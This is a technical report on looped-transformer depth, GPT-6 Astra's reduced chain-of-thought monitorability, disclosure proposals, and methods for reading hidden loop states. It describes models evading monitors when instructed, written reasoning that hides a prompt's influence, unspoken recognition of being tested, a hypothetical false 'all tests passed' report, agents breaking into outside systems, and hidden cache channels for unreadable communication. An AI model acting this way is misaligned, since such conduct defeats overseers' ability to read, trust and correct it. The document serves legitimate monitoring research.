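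Training can also increase how much a model can do without writing out its steps, even when its NLS depth stays the same. Sheffield and colleagues cite work that trains a model to carry out in a single pass several steps it would otherwise write out. They therefore recommend using NLS depth alongside direct tests of the chain of thought and of what a model can do without writing. For the same reason, when OpenAI's chief scientist compares GPT-6 Astra's depth with GPT-4's, the comparison does not by itself show how much each model can do without writing.

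### What extra layers buy without written reasoning

*Think Fast* (Gould, Ward and colleagues, 2026) more directly measures how long a task a model can complete when it is not allowed to write out its reasoning. The paper reports a time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, at which a model succeeds half the time. It estimates that a model needs about 1.3 times as many layers to double this horizon. If that held exactly, doubling the number of layers would make the horizon about six times as long, and even a modest increase in depth would matter for oversight.

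The estimate comes from experiments with open models. The researchers caution that several confounding factors affected those experiments and that they are not very confident in the exact figure. Depth is hard to separate from size in such models. According to the trend that Sheffield and colleagues found, an open model with 1.3 times the depth typically uses almost three times as many parameters per token, and the extra parameters may account for some of the improvement.

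It is even less certain that an extra loop helps as much as an extra layer, because a loop reuses existing weights instead of adding new ones. Huginn's results suggest that the difference can be large. Going from four loops to 32 raises its effective depth from 20 to 132, which would double the horizon about seven times if loops counted as layers. But its accuracy on GSM8K without written steps rose by less than two percentage points with the extra loops. Accuracy on one benchmark is not a time horizon, and a stronger model might gain more, but this gain is much smaller than the estimate would predict. Zhu and colleagues' arithmetic test suggests that loops can help more than this, so the value of a loop probably depends on how repetitive the task is.

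Looped models would allow a cleaner experiment than comparing different open models. A researcher could take one model trained with varying loop counts, turn off written reasoning, and measure its time horizon at each count. The weights and training data would be the same, so any change in time horizon would come from the number of loops.

The results would still depend on how well the test brings out what the model can do. Sheffield and colleagues warn that a model may perform below its ability when it has to answer immediately, while extensive training for the test may teach it skills it did not have.

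## GPT-6 Astra and the dispute over monitoring, disclosure and limits

On September 1, 2026, two days before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the technology publication The Information reported that the model uses recurrent depth. According to *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* (2026), an essay published the next day, the report compared OpenAI's method to Huginn's and said that OpenAI was limiting the technique to keep the chain of thought legible.

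Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied on X that the reporting was "confused". He wrote that the computational depth of OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". Gizmodo noted in *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks* that he did not deny the use of recurrent depth. Kahn (2026) reported in *AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step* that Pachocki also promised to share more details of the architecture later.

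### What OpenAI has left open

OpenAI has not confirmed how many loops Astra runs, which layers it repeats, or whether it could run more loops than it does now. The data and training section of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers filtered data and reinforcement learning, but not layers or loops, and the card's change log up to September 29 lists no addition about architecture. The guess in *How concerned should we be* is three or four loops, and the guess in the blog Astral Codex Ten is two to four. Both start from GPT-4's depth, which OpenAI never published. No other leading laboratory appears to have confirmed using looping in a flagship model, although people speculated in the spring that Anthropic's Claude Mythos used it.

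Pachocki's statement is consistent with Astra having four times the effective depth of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous model, because a model within a factor of two of GPT-4 can have anywhere from half to twice its depth. If GPT-4 has 120 layers, the figure Astral Codex Ten uses for illustration, Sol could have an effective depth of 60 and Astra one of 240.

Baert (2026), in *Recurrent KV cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth*, adds that Pachocki did not say whether he was counting depth for one token or for a whole answer. If Astra's loops share cache entries, the two figures could differ greatly. One reader replied that OpenAI's statements would then border on lies. There is no public evidence that Astra shares its cache this way.

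### How much harder Astra is to monitor

On the day it released Astra, OpenAI reported in its *Safety overview* (2026) that the model was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol and less likely to include incriminating information in its chain of thought.

In the tests behind this statement, a second model acts as the monitor. It reads some record of Astra's work on a task and has to answer a question about it. The question might be whether a hint influenced the answer, which theorem Astra used, or whether it cheated on a coding task. The score, called g-mean², multiplies the share of real cases that the monitor detects by the share of innocent cases that it clears. A monitor that detects 80% and clears 90% scores 0.72. OpenAI compared three kinds of monitor:

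| What the monitor reads | Astra's score compared with GPT-5.6 Sol's |
|---|---|
| Chain of thought only | Lower at most lengths of reasoning |
| Actions and final output only | Higher |
| Everything | Lower at most lengths of output |

Most of the drop in the first row occurs because Astra writes shorter chains of thought and more often leaves them empty or nearly empty. When both models write longer chains, most of the gap disappears. The gap remains in two test settings, one involving destructive actions and the other involving patients' opinions in health questions. In these settings, a change in the prompt shifts Astra's answers, but its written reasoning does not reveal this influence and gives a justification that appears independent of it.

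Astra can also control its reasoning text much better than earlier models. OpenAI gave models problems and told them how to reason, such as by using only lowercase letters. Among chains of thought of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra followed the instruction in 60.9%, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1% and GPT-5.5 in 1.7%. A model that can shape its reasoning on request might also be able to keep information out of it. Astra succeeded more often than GPT-5.6 Sol when OpenAI instructed it to evade its monitors, though apparently not on tasks that require written reasoning.

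The risk therefore depends heavily on how much Astra can do without writing out its reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tested the model before release, estimated this with competition mathematics problems that Astra had to answer immediately. Astra's time horizon, meaning how long a human would need for problems the model solves half the time, was 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute warned that the figure may be inflated because Astra may have seen some of the problems in training. It did not test whether Astra evades monitors and made no claim about how easy the model is to monitor overall.

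*Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* (2026) reaches a similar figure with a broader set of tasks. Members of the team behind *Think Fast* ran Astra on 37 of their benchmarks and compared its accuracy with GPT-5.5's:

| Accuracy without written reasoning | GPT-5.5 | Astra |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (abstract pattern puzzles) | 28% | 92% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (harder puzzles of the same kind) | 1% | 55% |
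| Looking up a chain of linked items | 63% | 100% |
| Competition mathematics | 39% | 77% |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |
| Crosswords | 14% | 24% |

The researchers estimate that Astra's horizon is probably between 15 and 40 minutes. The agreement with the institute's figure is weaker than it looks, because Astra scored at least 98% on ten of the benchmarks and the tests had too few long tasks to show where it fails. A direct calculation gave 2.5 hours. To get a more plausible number, the researchers added ten imaginary benchmarks, with tasks of 2 to 96 hours, and assumed that Astra would score zero on them. This lowered the estimate to 19 minutes, but other assumptions about the imaginary tasks changed it considerably. The increases in accuracy don't depend on those assumptions, so they are better evidence that Astra does more without writing out its reasoning, though a new prompt meant to elicit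 this ability may account for part of them.

### Whether added depth is part of the cause

Pachocki has said publicly that chain-of-thought monitoring is "trending in a negative direction" for reasons that don't depend on architecture. In the system card, OpenAI says more narrowly that it is "quite confident" that architectural changes do not explain Astra's greater control over its reasoning text, and "fairly confident" that training put no significant direct pressure on that text. OpenAI is still investigating the cause, but has found that the control increased along with the ability to work without written reasoning.

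The correlation does not rule out an indirect effect of architecture. More loops could let Astra do more without writing, leaving less for a monitor to read. OpenAI's denial covers only control over the text, and the card does not explain what increased Astra's ability to work without writing.

Training is a plausible alternative explanation for Astra's control over its chain of thought. OpenAI's earlier research had found that models struggled to control their chains of thought and that additional training after pre-training made them worse at it. Astra's control instead increased during reinforcement learning. The training may have changed, or a more capable model may respond differently to the same training.

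Redwood Research calls the cause unclear but considers the public evidence consistent with greater depth being a significant factor. This is a modest claim, since the same evidence is also consistent with better training. A rough calculation shows that depth could be large enough to matter. At the *Think Fast* rate of about 1.3 times as many layers for each doubling of the horizon, the increase from 3.6 to 30.9 minutes would require

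$$1.3^{\log_2(30.9/3.6)}\approx 2.3$$

times as many layers. Pachocki's statement allows a difference of up to four times between the two models. But the rate is uncertain, especially for loops, and the institute's figures may be inflated, so the calculation cannot show that depth was the cause.

Baert's experiment is equally hard to interpret. He gave models long chains of simple calculations and found that Astra could complete about four times as many steps as GPT-5.6 Sol and seven times as many as GPT-4. He noticed that Astra could find shortcuts, and when he blocked the most obvious ones, its lead over the other models fell to about threefold. If each layer did the same amount of work, twice the depth would not by itself explain a sevenfold lead over GPT-4. Astra may use its layers better, or its computation may include paths that Pachocki's count leaves out.

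Tests with filler text provide no clearer evidence of such paths. *Think Fast* reports that adding 500 meaningless tokens to the prompt raised Astra's accuracy on competition mathematics by about 12 points. This gain is consistent with a shared cache, but an ordinary transformer can also use filler positions to do more calculations in parallel.

OpenAI could separate these explanations by training three models on the same data with the same later training. One would have Astra's loops, another would run the same layers once, and the third would be as deep as the looped model but with separate weights for each layer. If the looped model and the deep unlooped model were both harder to monitor than the shallow one, depth would be responsible. If only the looped model were harder to monitor, the cause would be the reuse of layers. If all three were about equally hard to monitor, the data or the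 training would be the more likely cause. The comparison should also match the models' overall ability, because a deeper model may be better at everything.

This comparison would be affordable with small models, and developers often train such pairs when they choose an architecture. OpenAI's statement that the changes are not "differentially" due to architecture suggests that the company may have made such a comparison, but it has not published one. A cheaper test would be to run Astra itself with fewer loops. If its ability to reason without writing fell sharply while its performance with written reasoning stayed nearly the same, the loops would be a likely cause. The test would work only if Astra tolerates different loop counts, since a model trained for one fixed count may fail at others for unrelated reasons.

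### Whether other developers will add more loops

Several of the experts Kahn interviewed worried less about Astra itself than about OpenAI normalizing looping and rivals copying it and adding more loops. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the forecasting group AI Futures Project, told Pachocki that this concern remained even if OpenAI went no further. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research also warned of a race towards more recurrence, according to *How concerned should we be*.

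Shlegeris's colleague Ryan Greenblatt wrote that the change "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". After Pachocki replied, Greenblatt argued that even if the depth is low today, it could be a "dial" that OpenAI can turn up later. He asked whether Astra could run much deeper with little or no extra training, whether its unwritten reasoning had improved faster than the trend, and whether the design makes it natural to add far more depth in future models. He said he would be much less concerned if Astra runs only a few loops and adding more would bring little benefit.

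People on both sides of the dispute value chain-of-thought monitoring. Greenblatt and Kokotajlo co-wrote Korbak and colleagues' paper, as did Pachocki, according to The Next Web's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026).

Raschka considers looping "just a tiny architectural tweak". In his view, repeating layers does not suppress the chain of thought, and if Astra writes less because it computes more per token, a larger ordinary model would also write less. Astral Codex Ten explains Pachocki's position similarly, describing looping as another way to add layers. Raschka's account of the mechanism is more accurate than some of the news coverage. Kahn, for example, writes that looping reduces the computing power needed for each prompt, when it saves memory instead.

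The argument works for two models of the same fixed depth, but it doesn't address Greenblatt's point about adjustable depth. Deepening an untied model means training a new one, while a developer may be able to deepen a looped model just by raising its loop count. *How concerned should we be* agrees that equal depth warrants equal concern, but still treats looped models as more worrying because someone is more likely to build a very deep one. Redwood Research adds that even doubling depth through looping would equal years of ordinary growth.

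For now, there are practical reasons to keep loop counts low. The largest looped models with published designs use only two loops. Astral Codex Ten points out that each extra loop takes computing time the model could use to write more reasoning, so for a fixed amount of computing there is a best balance between the two. That balance could shift, as *How concerned should we be* suggests that recurrence becomes more practical when developers move computing power from pre-training to reinforcement learning. Nobody has published results on how a frontier model performs with dozens of loops, and those results would be better evidence of whether a race is likely than any argument about precedent.

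### What companies would report

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that if the report was true, OpenAI seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. The industry's written guidance is softer. In January 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that OpenAI helped to found, advised developers to prefer architectures that need a chain of thought for serial reasoning (*FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability*, 2026). The advice applies only "all else equal" and until other methods give similar insight, and it sets no maximum depth.

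UK AI Security Institute researchers gave an earlier warning about architecture in *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026), a report on how AI systems may become harder to audit, monitor and investigate. Redwood Research cites it for the claim that some architectural changes could significantly reduce monitorability. On September 10, a week after Astra's release, Redwood published a plan for making such changes visible, *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026). It asks AI companies for three things:

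| What companies would publish | Who would check it | When |
|---|---|---|
| The opaque serial depth of their models, and whether models exchange or store hidden states | An outside evaluator | Regularly |
| Evidence on how well monitors work, including tests that try to make models reason without writing | Outside experts, who would see the full results and run their own tests | About every six months, and possibly after a large increase in depth |
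| A policy on which architectures raise concern, what evidence would show that one is safe, and how they trade performance against monitorability | The public, with enough information to judge compliance | Once, with later changes made public |

The reports would cover every general-purpose model at least as capable as the best model publicly available six months earlier, including prototypes the company never releases. Otherwise, a company could develop and use a very deep model internally long before the public learned of it.

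A company could protect its trade secrets because the evaluator would not need to see the architecture. Interviews with employees could be enough, as long as employees also had a way to report false statements. The company could give its model's depth as a multiple of an open model's depth. For example, Huginn with 32 loops would be about 5.5 times as deep as Gemma 3 1B. Such a figure would also clarify Pachocki's comparison with GPT-4, whose depth is secret.

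Redwood also asks companies to describe separately any channels through which models pass parts of their caches to each other. Models could use these channels to communicate in a form that people can't read while adding little depth, so disclosing depth alone would not reveal them.

Redwood also suggests comparing ability with and without written reasoning, using a combined score such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges results from many benchmarks. If a new design raised the score without written reasoning much more than past trends would predict from its overall improvement, that would suggest the design favors hidden reasoning. This comparison would address Greenblatt's question about the trend without revealing Astra's loop count.

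The proposal has weaknesses. It is voluntary, and Redwood Research acknowledges that companies would have to share some intellectual property. Reports that a deep design performs well could also encourage rivals to copy it. If OpenAI is right that architecture did not cause the decline in Astra's monitorability, a depth report alone would have given no warning of the decline, so the plan also needs the separate evidence on monitoring.

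### Limits and legal duties

Disclosure would not stop a company from building a model that nobody can monitor, but there is little agreement on where to set a limit. *How concerned should we be* quotes Fabien Roger, who allows up to 100,000 serial operations between readable steps, ten times the threshold that *13 Arguments* suggested. By his count, GPT-3 uses about 400 serial operations per pass, so under his limit a model of that depth could make 250 passes before it emitted a token.

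Geoffrey Irving of the UK AI Security Institute doubts that such limits provide much safety. He asked experts in circuit complexity, the mathematical study of what circuits of a given depth can compute, and reports that a limit on depth helps only if it is very low. He calls a limit in the hundreds "a fake bound". *How concerned should we be* assumes that he means layers, in which case today's untied models may already be too deep for a limit to guarantee much. Depth could still help track change, which is how Redwood intends to use it.

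A ban on all looping would be easier to enforce but would match the risk poorly. It would prohibit Nanbeige4.2-3B, which applies 44 layers to each token, but permit Qwen3-235B, which applies 94.

OpenAI writes in the system card that it will not accept further degradation of monitoring "beyond a limit" unless it finds new ways to show that a model's alignment holds in new situations. It does not say what the limit is or who would decide that a model had crossed it. A limit on monitorability addresses the problem more directly than a limit on depth does, but a company can check whether a model meets it only after training the model, when it has already spent the money and has a strong reason to release it.

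The European Union already has a channel for the kind of monitorability report that Korbak and colleagues recommended. According to The Next Web, under the EU's code of practice such a report is filed with the AI Office, the EU body that oversees such models. This falls short of the public disclosure that Redwood wants.

In *Suspicious Minds*, published on the legal website Lawfare in November, Cullen O'Keefe and Christoph Winter (2026) make a legal case for monitorability. They argue that AI that nobody can monitor undermines accountability, and that gains in capability must not make AI harder to scrutinize. They begin with the summer's incidents in which agents from several companies broke into outside systems, including the July attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI platform Hugging Face. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, told Kahn that reading the agents' chains of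 thought was one of the few ways investigators could work out what had happened.

That experience supports a duty to keep readable records, but such a duty would still need a standard for how much unwritten computation is acceptable. It would also have to cover access, because outside investigators could have little to read even if a model wrote out every step. When the UK AI Security Institute tested Astra, outside users received only summaries of its reasoning, and up to 80% of these were missing in long simulated cyberattacks.

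## Methods for making the loops readable

A developer can record every hidden state its model computes, including those that never lead to a written token, but turning these states into something a monitor can use is hard. For a looped model, the method that takes the least compute is to log what the model would have written if it had stopped after each loop.

### Logging a token after every loop

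The software takes the hidden state at the end of each loop, passes it through the model's output layers and saves the most likely token. A monitor then reads the saved tokens alongside the chain of thought. The model never receives the log, so logging doesn't change its output.

Suppose that a coding model with four loops has run some tests and is reporting on them. It has written "All tests", and the prediction for the next token develops like this:

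| Loop | Leading token | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | failed | 55% |
| 2 | failed | 62% |
| 3 | passed | 51% |
| 4 | passed | 83% |

The visible text is "All tests passed". A full log adds four tokens at this position. A log that keeps only the changes adds one entry, "failed → passed, loop 3", which is enough to make a monitor check the test results.

The shorter log saves a lot of reading. Olszowiec and colleagues found that the first loop determines about 90% of Ouro-2.6B's answer tokens on MATH problems, so only about one token in ten would produce an entry. But the log omits every token for which the loops did useful computation without changing the leading token, and many of its entries would be harmless changes of wording, such as "big" to "large".

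An entry also doesn't show why the token changed. In the example, the log would be the same whether the third loop corrected a poor first guess by bringing in the test results from earlier in the text, or the model represented the failure correctly and then replaced it with a false report.

The log can also omit information that the next loop uses. Suppose the state consists of two numbers and the output layer reads only the first, giving "passed" if it is positive and "failed" if it is negative. Each loop adds the second number to the first.

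| State after loop 2 | Logged token | State after loop 3 | Logged token |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, 3) | failed | (2, 3) | passed |
| (−1, −3) | failed | (−4, −3) | failed |

After loop 2 the logs are identical, although the second number has already determined what happens next. In a real model, the output matrix responds to nearly every direction in the state, so the full list of token scores would usually be enough to work out the state's direction. But the log keeps only the highest scores, and nobody could read the rest as a sentence. Because the whole state still passes to the next loop, Redwood Research does not count tokens produced alongside it as reducing a model's opaque serial depth.

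Logging each loop's decoded output takes little compute in Ouro, which needs one extra multiplication by the output matrix per loop. In Huginn, running the two-layer coda after each of the first 31 loops would add 62 layer applications to the usual 132, an increase of about 47%. A developer could instead store the hidden states and decode only those from suspicious passages. At 16 bits per number, Huginn's 32 states take up about 338 kilobytes per token.

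The studies that decoded Huginn and Ouro loop by loop did not test whether the results help a monitor catch misbehavior. A developer could find out by giving the same monitor the chain of thought with and without the log and comparing its scores on the kind of tests OpenAI used for Astra.

### Training hidden states to match written steps

A developer can also train the hidden states to be readable. Fan, Svete and Lee (2026) did this with a method they call LOTUS in *Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers*. They turned untied models, the largest of them Llama-3.2-3B, into looped models by running the whole stack repeatedly.

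In the Llama versions, 150 blank positions stand between the question and the answer, in six blocks of 25. The model loops over these positions six times and then writes the answer. Each block corresponds to one step of a written solution. If the solution begins "10 × 3 = 30" and continues "5 × 8 = 40", training pushes the first block to predict the tokens of the first equation and the second block those of the second:

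$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{answer}}+\lambda\,\mathcal L_{\text{step}},\qquad \mathcal L_{\text{step}}=-\frac1N\sum_{i,j}\log p_{ij}(T_{ij})$$

Here $T_{ij}$ is token $j$ of step $i$, $p_{ij}$ is the probability distribution the model's output matrix produces at the matching position after the last loop, $N$ is the number of solution tokens, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the step loss. The loss covers only the final state of each position, so the states in earlier loops can encode anything. When Fan and colleagues applied the loss during the loops instead, accuracy was slightly lower (68.2% versus 70.0%).

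| Llama-3.2-3B on GSM8K | Accuracy | Time spent before the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Answers immediately | 38.3% | none |
| Loops, trained on answers only | 63.3% | not reported |
| LOTUS | 70.0% | 133 ms |
| Writes out its steps | 71.5% | 339 ms |

The written steps in this comparison are bare equations. When the solutions used full sentences, LOTUS scored 68.1% and written reasoning 68.4%, but LOTUS took 141 milliseconds before the answer, compared with 964 for written reasoning. The step loss, which trains the loops to be readable, also raised accuracy by almost seven points over training on answers alone.

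Fan and colleagues measured readability as well as accuracy. On the GSM8K test questions, the correct solution token ranked first at 70.9% of positions and in the top five at 85.8%. Of the numbers that belong to a different valid solution of the same problem, 64.0% appeared among the top five tokens at some position, and they received much higher probabilities than random numbers.

The readout could still mislead a monitor. LOTUS computes its answer from the hidden states, not the decoded tokens, and the main experiments do not test whether changing a state changes the answer. The step loss also scores each position separately. For 2 × 3 × 4, one solution starts with "2 × 3 = 6" and another with "3 × 4 = 12". If the model gives both some probability, the most likely tokens at each position could combine into "2 × 4 = 6", which belongs to neither solution. The model computes the positions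 together, which should make such mixtures less common, but the step loss does not specifically penalize them.

The method poses a deeper problem for oversight because it trains the states to resemble an approved solution. If a model reached its answer by an unexpected or forbidden route, the states might still show the textbook steps. Fan and colleagues tested the method only on mathematics, with training solutions that nearly always fit into six steps, and most of what a language model does has no comparable set of correct steps.

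How readable the states seem also depends on the method used to read them. In a second version, a separate decoder learned to turn the states into solution steps. This version reached 69.9% accuracy, almost the same as LOTUS. The full decoder recovered 64.5% of the solution tokens from the states, but its output matrix alone recovered only 12.4%.

### Passing decoded tokens to the next loop

A readable state may still be in a form that the next loop cannot use. *DiscoLoop* (Fu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports this in a small two-loop model trained on two invented worlds of 500 entities each. The model learned every fact about both worlds but was trained on two-hop questions only about the first.

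The plain looped model correctly answered 71.1% of new two-hop questions about the first world but only 8.3% about the second. In both worlds, the logit lens gave the correct bridge entity a probability of almost 100% after the first loop. For example, if the question was where Alice's spouse works, and the spouse was Bob, the bridge entity "Bob" was readable from the state after the first loop. In the second world, the second loop then usually failed to look up Bob's workplace.

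The state and the embedding of the bridge entity pointed in quite different directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.3. The block had learned to look up facts from clean embeddings. Fu and colleagues therefore mixed the embedding of the leading token into the state between the loops, without any further training:

$$\mathbf h\leftarrow(1-\alpha)\,\mathbf h+\alpha\,\text{norm}(\mathbf w_{\text{top}})$$

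With $\alpha=0.1$, accuracy on the second world rose from 8.3% to 25.9%, and with $\alpha$ around 0.5 it approached 100%. This is good evidence that the form of the state caused the failure. But the added token was nearly always correct, so the experiment doesn't show that adding a wrong name would produce the corresponding wrong answer.

Lam-Muir's small model showed the reverse, giving correct answers without readable intermediate entities. Lam-Muir attributes this difference to training. A readable intermediate entity is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a correct answer.

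DiscoLoop builds the same repair into the architecture. After every loop except the last, the model adds a blend of token embeddings to the hidden state:

$$\tilde{\mathbf h}=\mathbf h+\alpha\,\text{norm}\Big(\sum_v p_v\,\mathbf w_v\Big)$$

Here $p_v$ is the probability of token $v$ according to the output matrix, $\mathbf w_v$ is the token's embedding, and $\alpha$ sets how much of the blend to add. If "Bob" has a probability of 90% and "Ben" 10%, the blend is nine parts "Bob" to one part "Ben".

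DiscoLoop answered nearly all questions about both worlds correctly. When the questions were written as English sentences, it still got about 95% right for the second world. Fu and colleagues also trained three language models, each with 440 million parameters and four loops, on 20 billion tokens of ordinary text. DiscoLoop averaged 50.5% on seven benchmarks, compared with 49.3% for the plain looped model. The 1.2-point gap could partly be due to chance, because they trained only one model of each kind.

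These results measure accuracy. The near-perfect readability result is for the plain looped model, and Fu and colleagues did not test whether a monitor could follow DiscoLoop's reasoning from its decoded tokens.

The tokens may not show everything that reaches the next loop, because the original state $\mathbf h$ remains in the sum. The blend of tokens is also continuous. A mixture of 90% "Bob" and 10% "Ben" gives a different vector from a mixture of 80% and 20%, and the model could use that difference to carry information while "Bob" remains the leading token.

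For the tokens to be a true bottleneck, the model would have to choose one token per position after each loop and discard everything else. The third language model did only part of this. It used PonderLM, an earlier design that drops the hidden state but passes on the blend of embeddings instead of a single token. It averaged 49.8%, less than a point below DiscoLoop and no worse than the plain loop. It is unknown how much choosing a single token would lower the score. Such a model would also be harder to train, because gradients cannot pass back through that choice in the usual way.

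### Translating a state into sentences

The methods so far yield single tokens, whereas natural language autoencoders turn a hidden state into a short written description. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) introduced them in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* and tested them on Anthropic's Claude models and on open models such as Gemma-3-27B, none of which is known to be looped.

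The method uses two modified copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives a hidden state from one chosen layer, in place of a token's embedding, and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The reconstructor reads only those paragraphs and tries to produce the original state. It consists of the model's layers up to the chosen one, followed by a learned linear map. Training rewards descriptions from which the reconstructor can recover the state. The usual score is the fraction of variance explained:

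$$\text{FVE}=1-\frac{\mathbb E\,\|h-\hat h\|^2}{\mathbb E\,\|h-\bar h\|^2}$$

where $h$ is the true state, $\hat h$ the reconstruction and $\bar h$ the average state. Always guessing the average scores 0, and a perfect reconstruction scores 1.

This score doesn't require readable English, so the two copies could develop a private code. In some early runs, the text became garbled while the score rose. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first trained the verbalizer to imitate summaries that Claude had written of the preceding text, and later penalized it for changing its writing too much. The first stage gave scores of 0.3 to 0.4, and the full training raised them to 0.6 to 0.8.

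The descriptions contained information missing from the visible text. On 16 evaluations of Claude Opus 4.6, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked the descriptions of 50 response tokens per transcript for signs that the model recognized it was being tested. They found such signs in more than 5% of transcripts on ten evaluations, and on seven of those the model never mentioned a test in writing. In ordinary coding sessions the rate was 4%, which came from two sessions about designing evaluations.

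Editing a description can also change what the model does. Claude had to finish a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the description of the line break mentioned "rabbit". The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse and adjusted the related words, ran both descriptions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two results, $\Delta$, to the real state:

$$h\leftarrow h+\alpha\,\|h\|\,\frac{\Delta}{\|\Delta\|}$$

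With a large enough $\alpha$, Claude stopped ending the line with "rabbit" and most often used "mouse" or "house". The edit worked only about half the time, and some resulting lines were odd. Replacing the state outright with the edited reconstruction had no effect on Opus 4.6.

The descriptions also contain many false details, such as quotations that do not appear in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise relying on general themes, especially those that recur over several neighboring tokens. More fundamentally, a description can identify a state without explaining it. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites a closely related method whose descriptions identified the right state among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but simple linear probes were better at classifying the same states.

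A verbalizer can also score well by paraphrasing the text the model is reading, as *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) discusses. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) guards against this by testing for facts that a model can't or won't state when asked, such as the native language of someone who wrote an essay in English.

### Adapting an autoencoder to repeated states

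Paraphrasing the text would be a worse problem in a looped model. A token's states after loops 1, 2, 3 and 4 all come from the same text, so a description of that text fits all four and does not show what each loop did. A retrieval test for looped models should therefore use the same token's states after other loops as the wrong candidates.

The usual score could also be misleading. Suppose that 60% of the variance among states comes from differences between the average states of the four loops. A verbalizer could score 0.6 by writing only the loop number, such as "loop 3," without conveying anything about the text. To avoid this, developers would have to compute the score separately for each loop, using that loop's average as the baseline.

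The reconstructor needs changes too. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that the reconstructor builds its result from the state of a copy of the model that has just read a description inside a fixed prompt, not the original text. For an untied model, the developer only has to cut the copy off at the right layer. For a looped model, the developer also has to decide how many loops the copy should run while reading the description. The copy could run as many loops as the model under study, or always run the full number and learn a separate final map for each loop.

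Huginn adds a further difficulty because it starts from random noise. The states of its first loops still contain some of that noise, which no description of the prompt can predict, so low scores for those states would not necessarily mean that the verbalizer had missed something important.

Late loops pose the opposite problem, since their states hardly change. If a state has length 1 and a loop moves it by 2% of that length, the squared change is 0.0004. A reconstruction that leaves a fifth or more of the variance unexplained would usually lose a change that small. Describing the change itself, $h^{(r+1)}-h^{(r)}$, would be better.

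Two pieces of work suggest that describing a loop's effect in words is feasible. *Describing the computation performed in a stack of transformer layers* proposes a verbalizer that reads the difference between the input and output of a group of layers, such as a loop. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, report some success in adapting autoencoders to describe how a model's states differ from those of a fine-tuned version. Neither studied loops. Even with a good description of the change, an inspector would know only what the loop added, not which attention heads or earlier tokens it came from.

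The computation required would limit how often developers could use these methods. A verbalizer writes about 500 tokens for each state, so describing every loop would take about 2,000 tokens for each token of a four-loop model and 16,000 for Huginn with 32 loops. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues already consider it impractical to describe every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. Their main training stage for Gemma-3-27B took a day and a half on 16 H100 processors.

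### Monitoring activations while the model runs

An activation monitor is a probe that runs during the model's normal use. It multiplies a hidden state by learned weights and raises an alarm if the result passes a threshold. This takes very little computation, so it could check every token and every loop. But it needs labeled examples of what it should detect, and a linear probe may miss information that a model stores in a more complicated form.

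Such a monitor is useful only if it detects what a reader of the transcript would miss. The main evidence on looped models is not encouraging, since Kirin's probe on Ouro did no better than a language model that read the same text. Kirin's other probes transferred well between loops, at least at one layer, so a developer might not need a separate monitor for each loop.

Checking more loops also gives a monitor more chances to raise a false alarm. If it wrongly flags 1% of harmless states, and the errors in different loops are independent, it will wrongly flag 3.9% of harmless tokens in a four-loop model and 27.5% with 32 loops. In practice the errors would overlap because successive states resemble each other, but developers would still have to set the threshold for the whole sequence of loops.

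Activation oracles are language models that answer written questions about another model's hidden state, such as whether that model recognizes that it is being tested. A developer could ask an oracle what changed between two loops. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that rewording a question shifted their oracles' scores by up to ten points either way, and that the oracles sometimes invented detailed explanations. An oracle can also guess an answer from the wording of the question, without using the hidden state.

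### Three tests for a readout

Before relying on any of these methods, a developer needs to know whether the readout predicts the model's behavior, whether changing it changes the answer, and whether it still works after training that rewards only results.

| Method | Predicts behavior | Changing it changes the answer | Survives training on results | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-loop log | Often predicts the next token; not tested on misbehavior | Not tested in Huginn or Ouro | Not tested | One pass through the output layers per loop |
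| LOTUS | Matches 70.9% of solution tokens | Not tested | No sign that readability arises without the step loss | No loss of accuracy compared with answer-only training |
| DiscoLoop | Bridge readable in the plain loop, though most answers in the second world were wrong | Adding the correct token repaired answers in the plain loop | Not tested | No loss of accuracy compared with the plain loop |
| Natural language autoencoder (no looped models) | Tracks signs of test recognition | About half the time in the couplet | Can be retrained afterwards | About 500 tokens per state |
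| Activation monitor | Predicts some wrong answers in Ouro, but the text does as well | Steering Ouro brought no consistent gain | Not tested | One small calculation per state |

The second test requires care because a log or description is only a copy, and editing it doesn't affect the model. The researcher has to change the state itself to match the edited text. LOTUS would be convenient for this. A researcher could take a problem whose first step gives 30, replace the first block's states with those from a similar problem whose first step gives 36, and check whether the answer changes to match. If the readout changed but the answer didn't, the readable steps would play no part in producing the answer. The other blocks may already hold results that depend on the first block, so the researcher should make the swap at several points during the loops.

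The third test matters most for commercial models, which developers train heavily by reinforcement learning. Ouro's early loops give usable predictions because pre-training scored the prediction from each loop. If later training rewards only correct final answers, nothing directly preserves those early predictions. They could remain readable anyway, or the model could start using the early loops in a way that the output matrix no longer captures.

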